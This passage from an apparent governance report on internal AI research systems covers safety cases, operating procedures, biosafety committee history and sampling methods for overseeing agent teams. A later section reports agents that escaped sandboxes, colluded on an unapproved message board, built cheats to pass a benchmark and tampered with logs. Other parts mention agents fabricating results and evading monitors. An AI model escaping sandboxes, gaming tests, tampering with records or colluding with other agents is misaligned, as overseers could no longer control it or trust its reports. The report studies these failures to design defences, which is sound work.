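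Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined physicists' reasons for thinking that colliders would not cause a catastrophe. The best known is that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying it. This isn't quite enough, because debris from a cosmic ray moves fast, while debris from a head-on collision in a machine may be slow and more likely to interact with ordinary matter. An analysis from 1999 therefore estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make when they hit each other in space, and how many of those would end up in new stars and destroy them. From the observed rate of exploding stars, it put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year of operation.

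Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of reasoning in 2005. If planets and stars were often destroyed this way, the only people around to study the question would be those whose planet and stars had survived, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. Their result supported the original conclusion, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on a flawed safety argument.

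Ord and colleagues draw a more general lesson. When experts report that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, they are giving the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. They can't include the chance that they've made a mistake they don't know about. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the risk of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, which is the number the report gives. P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument is flawed. Suppose the report gives a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000. Catastrophe is still unlikely even if there is a flaw, so the reader also puts P(X|not A) at one in 1,000.

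P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the report gave. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation of the first would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the report had given a probability that low, the same two guesses about flaws would still put the risk at about one in a million.

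Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 may be too low a guess for the chance of a flaw. They cite a statistical model in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. People also make mistakes in simple sums even when lives depend on them, and hospital studies have found dosing error rates of 1 to 2%. The strangelet analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

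"Probing the Improbable" sorts errors into three kinds, which a reviewer could use to decide where to look. First, the calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Second, the model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Third, the background theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

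For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the risk of destruction had to stay below about one in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument that it was. They wanted people from outside theoretical physics to work on the question before the LHC went ahead, though they didn't expect anyone to wait.

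### Objections to the flawed-argument formula

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so critics have to object to how people use it. They could point out that a flawed argument may have overstated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

Ord and colleagues argue that although any safety argument might contain a flaw, adding a second one helps if it doesn't depend on the first. They praise the 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, which Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings, for giving three such arguments, all of which would have to fail for there to be a danger. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, they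 would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The paper argues that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related objection called Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by threatening an enormous harm that almost certainly won't happen. It replies that AI is different because the probabilities of harm that people claim are far from tiny.

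Ord and colleagues apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

The formula's weakest point is probably P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Nobody knows how to estimate it, and it affects the answer as much as the chance of a flaw does. Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, as the history of RHIC suggests. So the formula is better for showing that a tiny risk estimate can't be trusted than for producing a replacement.

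Safety cases for AI research systems rarely include figures like one in a billion, but the formula can matter for larger risks too. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 risk that its agents sabotage the next model. The board thinks there is a one in five chance that the developer's argument is flawed, which seems fair given what outside reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case. If the argument is flawed, the board puts the risk of sabotage at one in 50. The overall risk is then about one in 250, forty times the developer's figure. The board would learn more by asking for a second, independent argument than for a better version of the developer's estimate.

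### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent almost two years investigating why and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the pipes there could reach 400 degrees. The crew couldn't get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher. The flaws dated from the original design in about 1969 and from changes in about 1979 and 1989.

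The Ministry of Defence had a good chance to find them. From 2002 its regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, and the Nimrod's was written between April 2001 and March 2005. It cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

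The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard from the hot duct that caused the fire was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. When it dealt with the remaining hazards, it classed the duct as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while this work was still going on, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

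QinetiQ was supposed to read the reports, check that BAE Systems had classified each risk properly and backed up its claims with evidence, and tell the project team what was wrong. Instead it sent someone badly briefed to the critical handover meeting, where nobody from QinetiQ asked a searching question, and then signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. This happened partly because nobody had settled what QinetiQ's job was. David (2012), in *Challenges for MoD ISAs*, notes that QinetiQ was never formally the auditor, acted in practice as an adviser, and was anxious not to lose the project team's business.

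All this rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years, which made the safety case a paperwork exercise. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew it existed.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he thought were invaluable when people used them to think. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that they are about managing risk, not assuming safety. He thought each type of aircraft should have a single short case that lasts as long as the aircraft does, backed by a single register of risks. The case should also be easy to understand, proportionate to the risk, and available to the people who need it.

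One recommendation is that the military stop outsourcing its safety cases and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The people closest to a system know how it really works, so they should help write the safety case, and independent reviewers should check it. For an AI research system, the engineers who deal with the agents every day should help write the safety case, instead of having a consultant write it for them.

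Haddon-Cave also complained that audits tended to check process rather than substance. An auditor could confirm that a hazard list existed, had the right format and carried the right signatures without asking whether hot pipes should be next to fuel. He endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they aren't, rather than argue that the system is safe.

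The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (2009). The most important was to create a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The Ministry of Defence (MOD 2009) promised it by April 2010 and said it would include an independent body to audit air safety. But the regulator did not get the final say on whether an aircraft may fly. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the government's statement that the heads of the armed services must keep that decision. The ministry also came to expect harder questions from its independent advisers. David reports that by 2012 it had ended the contracts of some who weren't challenging enough.

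### Why the outcomes differed

The cases need careful comparison, because a reactor that never melts down and a collider that never destroys the Earth are weak evidence that anyone reviewed them well. But a lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the loss of the Nimrod. The danger of a hot pipe near leaking fuel is far easier to understand than the effect of observer selection on estimates from cosmic rays. BAE Systems and QinetiQ had plenty of people who could have understood it, but nobody at QinetiQ read the reports. In the formula's terms, QinetiQ's signature made the project team more confident in the argument without reducing the chance that it was flawed.

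The reactor and Nimrod reviews also treated unfinished work very differently. The reactor committee supported NuScale's design but named the items it still wanted to see. The NRC's staff had to answer in writing, and the committee returned to the subject three months later. For the Nimrod, the ministry's team and its adviser signed off a hazard list with 40% of the hazards still open, in what Haddon-Cave describes as a PowerPoint session. An AI developer's board could avoid this with fairly little effort by keeping its own list of open hazards, with a name and a date for each, and by making its approval lapse if a hazard is still open after its date.

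It also helped that physicists published their safety arguments, because people who hadn't written them found the flaw, although it took years. The Nimrod's ground crew could have told the authors about fuel leaks if they had known there was a safety case to comment on. Most safety cases for internal AI systems will be confidential for good reasons, so a board may be their only outside reader and can't count on anyone else to catch what it misses.

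Whether a system is already running also affects its review. The reactor committee raised its doubts about the plant near Detroit before construction began, and the AEC still went ahead. The Nimrod safety case covered an aircraft that the RAF was flying every week and did not want to ground. An AI research system that has run for six months without an incident will put its reviewers in a similar position. They should ask what those six months tested, because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years with a dangerous duct.

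## Writing the operating procedures

Even a well-reviewed design leaves people with decisions to make while the system runs. For example, the reviewers may have approved agents without internet access, but if an agent requests it at night, the engineer on duty has to know whether to grant it. Operating procedures settle such questions in advance. For an AI research system, they should cover at least the subjects below.

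| Subject | What the rules settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which people and which agents may use the system | The training team may start runs; the sales team has no access |
| Permission levels | What each user may read, write and run | Checker agents can read results but can't edit them |
| Approvals | Which actions wait for a person | Two engineers approve any change to the main training code |
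| Compute and spending | How much the system may use, and who can raise the limit | 2,400 chips, and $5,000 a day on outside services |
| Logging | What the system records and who can alter the record | No agent can edit or delete a log |
| Change control | Which changes need fresh approval | Giving agents a new tool needs the board's approval |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, who hears of it and how soon | The duty engineer tells the head of safety within an hour |
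| Pausing and restarting | What stops the system and what has to happen before it restarts | Someone outside the team tests the fix first |

A company also needs a list of things that nobody may do. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose these lists, and their examples include agents putting code into production on their own and a model modifying its own weights. They also include access to clusters of chips, but a company can't ban that outright, because an AI research system needs chips to run experiments. The procedure has to specify which clusters the system may use and how many chips.

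Change-control rules can easily be too narrow. According to Kwon and Casper, people inside a company can often rewrite a model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines and connect it to different tools. These changes can alter the system a great deal without changing the model, so a rule that covers only new models would miss them.

Companies sometimes pause a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. A company would do well to set its restart conditions in advance, since the pressure to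 restart is greatest while hundreds of people are waiting for their tools. Clinical trials go further and set numerical thresholds for some of their stopping conditions.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. Applying this principle in a procedure means specifying what happens to half-finished work. If the duty engineer stops 300 agents while some of them are writing to a shared dataset, someone has to find out which entries are incomplete.

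### Usage policies and oversight frameworks

Stix and colleagues would put most of these rules into two documents, starting with the internal usage policy. This policy might give full access to selected staff, such as security researchers, and limited or no access to product and sales teams. Staff would first complete training and commit to the policy, much as customers agree to terms of service.

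The policy would treat AI systems as users too, each with its own identity and permissions. A policy written only for employees would not cover most users of a system in which agents start other agents.

Some of the limits come from chemical regulation. A US manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical without the usual notice must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will supply or expose. A usage policy could likewise cap the number of staff and agents with access. Stix and colleagues want access to narrow as systems become more capable. Commercial pressure will usually favor wider access, because demand is highest for the most capable system.

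The second document, the oversight framework, sets out how the board enforces the first. It specifies what information the board can demand, what tools it has, and what it may tell outsiders. Stix and colleagues suggest daily reviews of usage, regular audits of permissions (especially after a near-miss), and incident exercises before staff get access. Software would flag unusual activity and lock out users who break the rules.

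Daily reviews would be demanding for outside experts with other jobs, so in practice employees or software would do most of them, and the board would depend on their summaries. But it is more plausible that companies would keep the necessary records than it was in April 2025, when Stix and colleagues cited evidence that companies were not monitoring internal use. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs of its coding agents that include the user's original request, the agent's tool use, approval decisions, and any attempts blocked by network rules.

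### A sample procedure

Suppose an agent needs a dataset on a university's server, and the network blocks access. A short procedure, with illustrative numbers, might read as follows.

*Requests for wider network access*

1. This procedure applies to every agent in the system, including agents that other agents start. By default, agents can reach only the company's internal code and data stores.
2. The agent files a request stating the address, the task, what it will send and receive, and how long it needs access. It may continue with other work, but it may not ask another agent to fetch the material.
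3. The duty engineer may approve downloads from an address on the approved list for up to 24 hours. Any other address, or any permission to send data out, also needs approval from a security engineer outside the project.
4. Nobody may use this procedure to give an agent access to model weights, monitoring software or services that rent out computing power. Those requests go to the safety advisory board as changes to the design.
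5. The network gateway opens only the approved address, only for that agent, and closes it when the time runs out. Agents that it starts do not inherit the access.
6. If nobody answers within four hours, the request fails.
7. If an agent tries to get around a refusal, the duty engineer suspends it and every agent it started, preserves the logs and tells the head of safety within an hour. If a second agent does so within a week, the duty engineer pauses the whole system.
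8. The system restarts after the security team has explained the cause in writing, someone outside the project has tested the fix, and the head of safety has agreed. It restarts with a tenth of the agents.
9. Each month, internal auditors check a random sample of approvals and refusals and report to the board.

The duty engineer should see the agent's original task next to the request, because the agent's account of why it needs access may be mistaken or, if the agent is scheming, deliberately false. Another agent can screen requests and comment on them, but only a person can approve them. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand how the oversight works.

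The procedure could also fail by being too slow. If agents lose half a day whenever they need a dataset, the team will keep asking to add addresses to the approved list until it restricts very little. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network rules block or interrupt its coding agents, and where the rules need adjusting. A board could ask for the same figures, along with every address added to the list since its last meeting.

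### Who drafts, who approves and who checks

Advisers can draft rules like these, approve rules that staff have drafted, or check that people and agents follow them. Drafting takes a lot of time and detailed knowledge of the system. Approving rules requires enough distance from the drafting to notice what is missing, and checking compliance requires access to records of what people and agents did.

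The Overseeing Board that Stix and colleagues propose would do all three for the usage policy. The case for this is that few people understand such systems well, and that whoever wrote a rule knows its purpose and can tell a harmless breach from a serious one. A single body is also quicker and avoids the kind of confusion over roles that hampered the Nimrod's independent adviser.

A board that wrote the operating procedures has an interest in blaming an incident on someone who broke a rule rather than on the rule itself. Suppose an agent with approved access to a public website posts part of the company's training code there. The board can blame the engineer who approved the request too quickly and leave in place a bad rule that could cause another incident. This can happen even when the board acts in good faith, because people tend to read their own drafts as they meant them and are likely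 to miss the same gap twice.

If the people who drafted a procedure also approve it, it gets no independent review, even though the paperwork will show both a draft and an approval.

Ideally, the staff who run the system would write the first draft, as Haddon-Cave wanted for safety cases, and the board would approve it or send it back. Internal or external auditors could then do the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors compare actual deployment decisions with the company's stated thresholds, verify that incidents led to changes, and read unredacted minutes of the directors' and risk committee's discussions to see whether a deployment went ahead despite unresolved objections. Auditors could read the advisory board's minutes for the same purpose, since the board can't credibly do this check on itself.

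A small company may not have enough qualified people to have separate groups draft, approve and check the rules. Members who helped draft a rule can still abstain from approving it, and someone else can lead the check. The checker should also report rules that failed even though everyone followed them, because a compliance check alone won't find these failures.

### How biologists wrote the rules for recombinant DNA

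Biologists have fifty years of experience dividing up this work. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Many used *E. coli*, which lives in people, and some feared they might accidentally start an epidemic. In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to put off the riskiest experiments. That October, on the committee's advice, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created what became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

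More than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They proposed that research go ahead with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. The RAC and NIH turned this principle into the NIH Guidelines, published in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory for harmless organisms to one with airlocks and protective clothing. They also required NIH-funded institutions to set up what are now called Institutional Biosafety Committees, which apply the national rules to particular experiments.

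NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on guidelines instead of legislation. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives two of his reasons: scientists would accept guidelines more readily, and NIH could revise them more easily. Institutions that ignored the guidelines could still lose their funding. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* notes that the guidelines cover all of a funded institution's recombinant DNA research, even projects with no federal money.

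The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate research that it also paid for. Fredrickson's arrangements partly met this objection. The RAC debated in public, and NIH published the transcripts. In 1978 the government added lay members, including a former congressman as chair. Fredrickson had doubted that they could follow the science, but later supported the change because it eased political tension.

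The first big revision took effect in January 1979. It relaxed containment for work with *E. coli*, after such experiments had produced no harmful effects, and included a procedure for further revisions. It also made the researchers' own institutions responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules. This moved some of the policing, and with it the conflict of interest, from the agency that funded the research to the universities that received the grants.

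### Why the national committee stopped reviewing cases

In the 1980s, the RAC also began to review gene therapy trials, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients. It approved its first clinical protocol in 1988, amid controversy over the researchers' reluctance to share safety information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was also reviewing gene therapy, and in 1997 it became the only body with authority to approve trials, leaving the RAC with an advisory role. Two years later, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found several failures of oversight. NIH responded in 2000 by putting the RAC's advisory review before local review.

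By 2014 the RAC was choosing as few as 20% of the protocols for public review. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) recommended limiting these reviews to exceptional cases. A protocol would qualify if other bodies couldn't review it adequately and it met at least one of three criteria: it used a new technique for the first time in people, relied on an unproven type of preclinical safety test, or might have toxic effects that were not widely known. NIH's director could also select protocols that raised serious social or ethical concerns. The Institute wanted the director to choose all the cases, in consultation with other overseers, because it thought that letting the RAC both select and review them made the committee "self-perpetuating".

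After NIH adopted a version of this, the RAC reviewed three of the next 275 protocols, according to NIH figures reported by RAPS (2018), a society of regulatory professionals. One commenter on NIH's later proposals suggested that RAC members might have picked more if allowed to. The 2025 executive order created the same problem for the reactor committee. A board that chooses its own cases may seek out unnecessary work, but if someone else chooses them, the board may have almost nothing to review.

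NIH ended the case reviews in April 2019, arguing that the field had matured, that sponsors were sending the same documents to two agencies, and that there wasn't enough evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research (NIH, 2019). James Wilson, in *The RAC Retires after a Job Well Done*, called the committee's oversight essential to the field's development but thought this was the right time for the committee to step down. Wilson is a gene therapy researcher, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the point about duplication seems fair because the FDA already had the power to stop a trial.

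Local committees may have lost more than the applicants gained. Some commenters said that these committees lacked the expertise to review clinical protocols and relied on the RAC's public discussions. NIH replied that this claim undermined the committees' authority and that they could bring in experts. NIH was stating what it expected of the committees and gave no data on what they could do. NIH also stopped updating a public database of gene therapy trials. The Institute of Medicine had wanted to keep the database's key function, pooling reports of side effects, because some dangers show up only in comparisons of several trials.

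### How well the local committees work

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) reports that there are now thousands of local committees. Each has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that most also oversee other dangerous biological research. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. That is reassuring about the research, but it is weak evidence that the committees were effective, because the early fears may have been exaggerated.

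Surveys tend to rely on the people who do the work. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a 2024 survey that approached 1,096 biosafety professionals and committee contacts, of whom 541 answered at least some of the questions. Respondents rated effectiveness from 1 to 5. Such ratings can show what practitioners think of the rules, but practitioners have a stake in the answer, and the half who didn't reply may think differently.

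Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings, which at least show who attended. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record an online meeting scheduled for half an hour, with nine members present and no requests from the public to attend. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025) list six members present and seven absent at a meeting in July. Two meetings are too few to judge thousands of committees, and a short meeting may just mean a short agenda. But enough minutes are now online that someone could compare hundreds of committees on attendance, time per project and how often they ask for changes.

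Inspections could provide better evidence, but they too are mostly local. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering most hazardous biological research in laboratories. The draft, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), assigns laboratory inspections to each institution's own biosafety officer. At institutions that do the most dangerous work, the officer must also be a voting member of the committee, and so would inspect compliance with conditions they had voted on. The duties the draft lists for NIH include approving each institution's written assurance and checking its response to serious incidents, but not routine inspections.

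The draft would give local committees more freedom over low-risk work. According to NIH (2026), a committee now needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level of any project. Under the new policy, it could do this on its own for moderately dangerous organisms, and for more dangerous ones once NIH had approved a first request. A single member could approve some low-risk research for the committee. In return, institutions would have to publish their incident reports as well as their minutes. NIH accepted comments until 19 October, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) had scheduled the final policy for the fall.

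The government is moving back towards national review for the most dangerous experiments. FASEB's *Washington Update* describes a new Independent Third-Party Review Board for federal oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful.

### Rules for a system that changes every week

A biosafety committee that meets once a month and approves projects for three years could not keep up with an AI research system, but the way NIH's draft sorts decisions would still be useful. The draft allows one member to approve minor amendments if that member tells the committee immediately and the approval is recorded in the next meeting's minutes. A board could let the duty engineer approve bug fixes, have one board member approve new data sources within a day, and reserve new models and wider permissions for the full board.

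Under the draft, researchers must submit any change that may alter the risk, so they are the first to judge which changes are minor. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in AI law. A company can reduce the problem by defining the categories of change using features that software can detect, such as a new tool, a different permission or an edit to an agent's standing instructions. Auditors can then check a sample of the changes that researchers called minor.

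The way NIH relaxed its rules is harder to copy. By 1979, scientists had several years of experience with *E. coli*, and the bacterium changed little from year to year. A developer may replace the model behind its agents several times in a year, and the old model's good record is weak evidence about the new one. A scheming model might also behave better when it is being watched, which bacteria don't do. So if a board relaxes a rule because an agent has proved reliable, the stricter rule should return automatically when the model changes.

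Under its draft, NIH would publish its decisions to lower containment so that other committees could follow them. This works because laboratories across the country use the same named organisms. AI companies build different systems and keep the details secret, so one company's decision would rarely be a good precedent for another.

Sharing incident reports looks more promising. The draft proposes a national centre where institutions could report near-misses in confidence. NIH could not use those reports to punish anyone, provided there had been no infection or release into the environment. If an AI agent at one company finds a way around a network block, agents at other companies may find it too, so an early warning would help their engineers. Companies would probably need similar protection before they reported such incidents to outsiders.

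NIH could enforce its guidelines on recombinant DNA research by withholding grants, which is the part of its system that AI companies most clearly lack. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, and none passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working. If an AI company's own procedures persuade legislators that they don't need to act, nobody outside the company may be able to enforce those procedures.

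## Overseeing teams of AI agents while they run

Someone has to notice a problem before people can follow the operating procedures for it. An engineer can read one agent's log, but several hundred agents produce far more text than anyone can read. Some problems also arise between agents, so they don't show up in any one agent's log.

### How a group can fail when each agent looks sound

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the main ways groups of agents fail.

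Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles in simulated traffic. One had learned American rules and pulled over to the right, while the other had learned Indian rules and pulled over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. Either trained model would have seemed competent if tested alone. In an AI research system, one agent might remove duplicate examples from a dataset while another, also following its instructions, adds extra copies of rare examples.

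Conflict occurs when agents' goals overlap only partly and they settle on an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models shared a fishing lake or a pasture, or had to limit industrial pollution. Even the best models of the time ruined the resource in nearly half the runs. Agents in a research system can come into conflict even when they all work for the same company, if the system scores each one on its own results. An experimenter agent would then have a reason to claim chips early and keep them.

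Collusion is cooperation that the designers don't want, usually secret and harmful to someone else. It matters most where safety depends on some agents checking others, and it can arise without anyone intending it. After German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, apparently because the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Reviewers of an AI research system should look for signs of collusion, such as checkers that almost never reject anything, even if they find no evidence of a plan.

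Errors can also spread through a group of agents regardless of the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they asked it ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce that drop, and a reviewer who compared one version with the next could easily miss such a small loss. Current models would probably lose less, but agents that pass summaries down a long chain should also pass on the original data so that the last agent can check the summary against it.

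### The agents that shared a message board

The OpenAI models that broke out of their sandbox and compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 worked as a group. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved.

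OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them used the board between 7 and 13 July. They took four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was collusion. A reviewer reading only one sandbox's records could have missed its scale.

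The security news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, and blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. One of the lessons OpenAI lists is that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. For example, a flaw that lets agents out of a sandbox shouldn't also let them edit the record of how they escaped.

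OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its directors' Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review of the incident. Overseeing such a review is a sensible job for directors, but it begins after the damage is done. To act in May, any board would have needed someone to tell it what the agents were doing.

METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaving agents built by major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments, some fabricated results, and others went against what their users wanted. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. The 44 cases show that the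 July incident wasn't isolated, but not how common such behaviour is, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs went well.

### Why people can't read everything

Suppose a developer runs 950 agents for 21 hours to search DNA databases for new enzymes, producing roughly 20,000 agent-hours of work. Five full-time reviewers work a combined 200 hours a week. If they needed an hour to follow each hour of an agent's work, the review would take about two years. If they could skim ten times as fast, it would still take about ten weeks.

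So reviewers have to sample. Let p be the share of runs that contain a particular fault, and n the number of runs that the reviewers pick at random. Each run has a probability of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so all n are free of it with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty run is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At twelve minutes per run, the five reviewers can read 1,000 runs a week. If the fault occurs in one run in 10,000, their chance of finding a case that week is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 30,000 runs, which would take thirty weeks.

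| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of finding a case in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300,000 |

As a rule of thumb, if a fault occurs in a fraction p of runs, a board needs to sample about 3/p runs at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same rule, if 1,000 random runs contain no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. The 400-agent system from the worked design review completes 2,000 runs a day, so that rate would produce about six faulty runs daily.

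These figures are optimistic because they assume that a reviewer who reads a faulty run always recognises the fault. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty runs they read, they need to read twice as many runs. A sample of single runs can also miss failures that arise between agents. Sampling whole tasks and following each one through every agent that handled it helps catch these failures.

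How much a rare fault matters depends on the harm it can do. A harmless bug in one run in 10,000 isn't worth a week of anyone's time, but a single run that plants a back door in the next model could be a disaster. Random sampling is useful for measuring common faults but does little to prevent rare, severe ones. To prevent those, a developer has to rely more on limiting what the agents can do.

### Approvals and better-aimed samples

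Current guidance on AI agents has four principles for systems in operation: human oversight, legibility, runtime assurance and interruptibility. Human oversight means people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky an action is and how easily it could be reversed. Singapore's framework for AI agents suggests asking for approval when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or a limit set by the user applies.

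The hard part is keeping the number of approvals low enough for people to think about each one. If each of 400 agents asks for one approval a day, and each approval takes five minutes, reviewing them takes 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for about four engineers. People who see many requests get used to clicking yes, and attackers can exploit this by making a bad request look routine.

A developer can reduce approvers' workload by requiring approval at the point where results leave the system. In the worked example, an engineer had to approve only the few settings about to go into the large model, rather than 2,000 training runs a day. The developer can also test its approvers by inserting requests they should refuse and counting how many they catch. People can approve actions less often and still supervise the agents. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use suggest that experienced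 users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often.

Reviewers can also focus their samples on the runs most likely to have problems. Suppose a screening program flags 2% of runs, and these include 80% of the faulty ones. If one run in 10,000 is faulty overall, one in 250 of the flagged runs is faulty. Reading 1,000 flagged runs gives a 98% chance of finding at least one faulty run, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size. This method misses the other 20% of faulty runs, which may be the most serious, since an agent that conceals its actions would also avoid triggering the flags. So reviewers should still spend some of their time, perhaps a fifth, on runs chosen at random.

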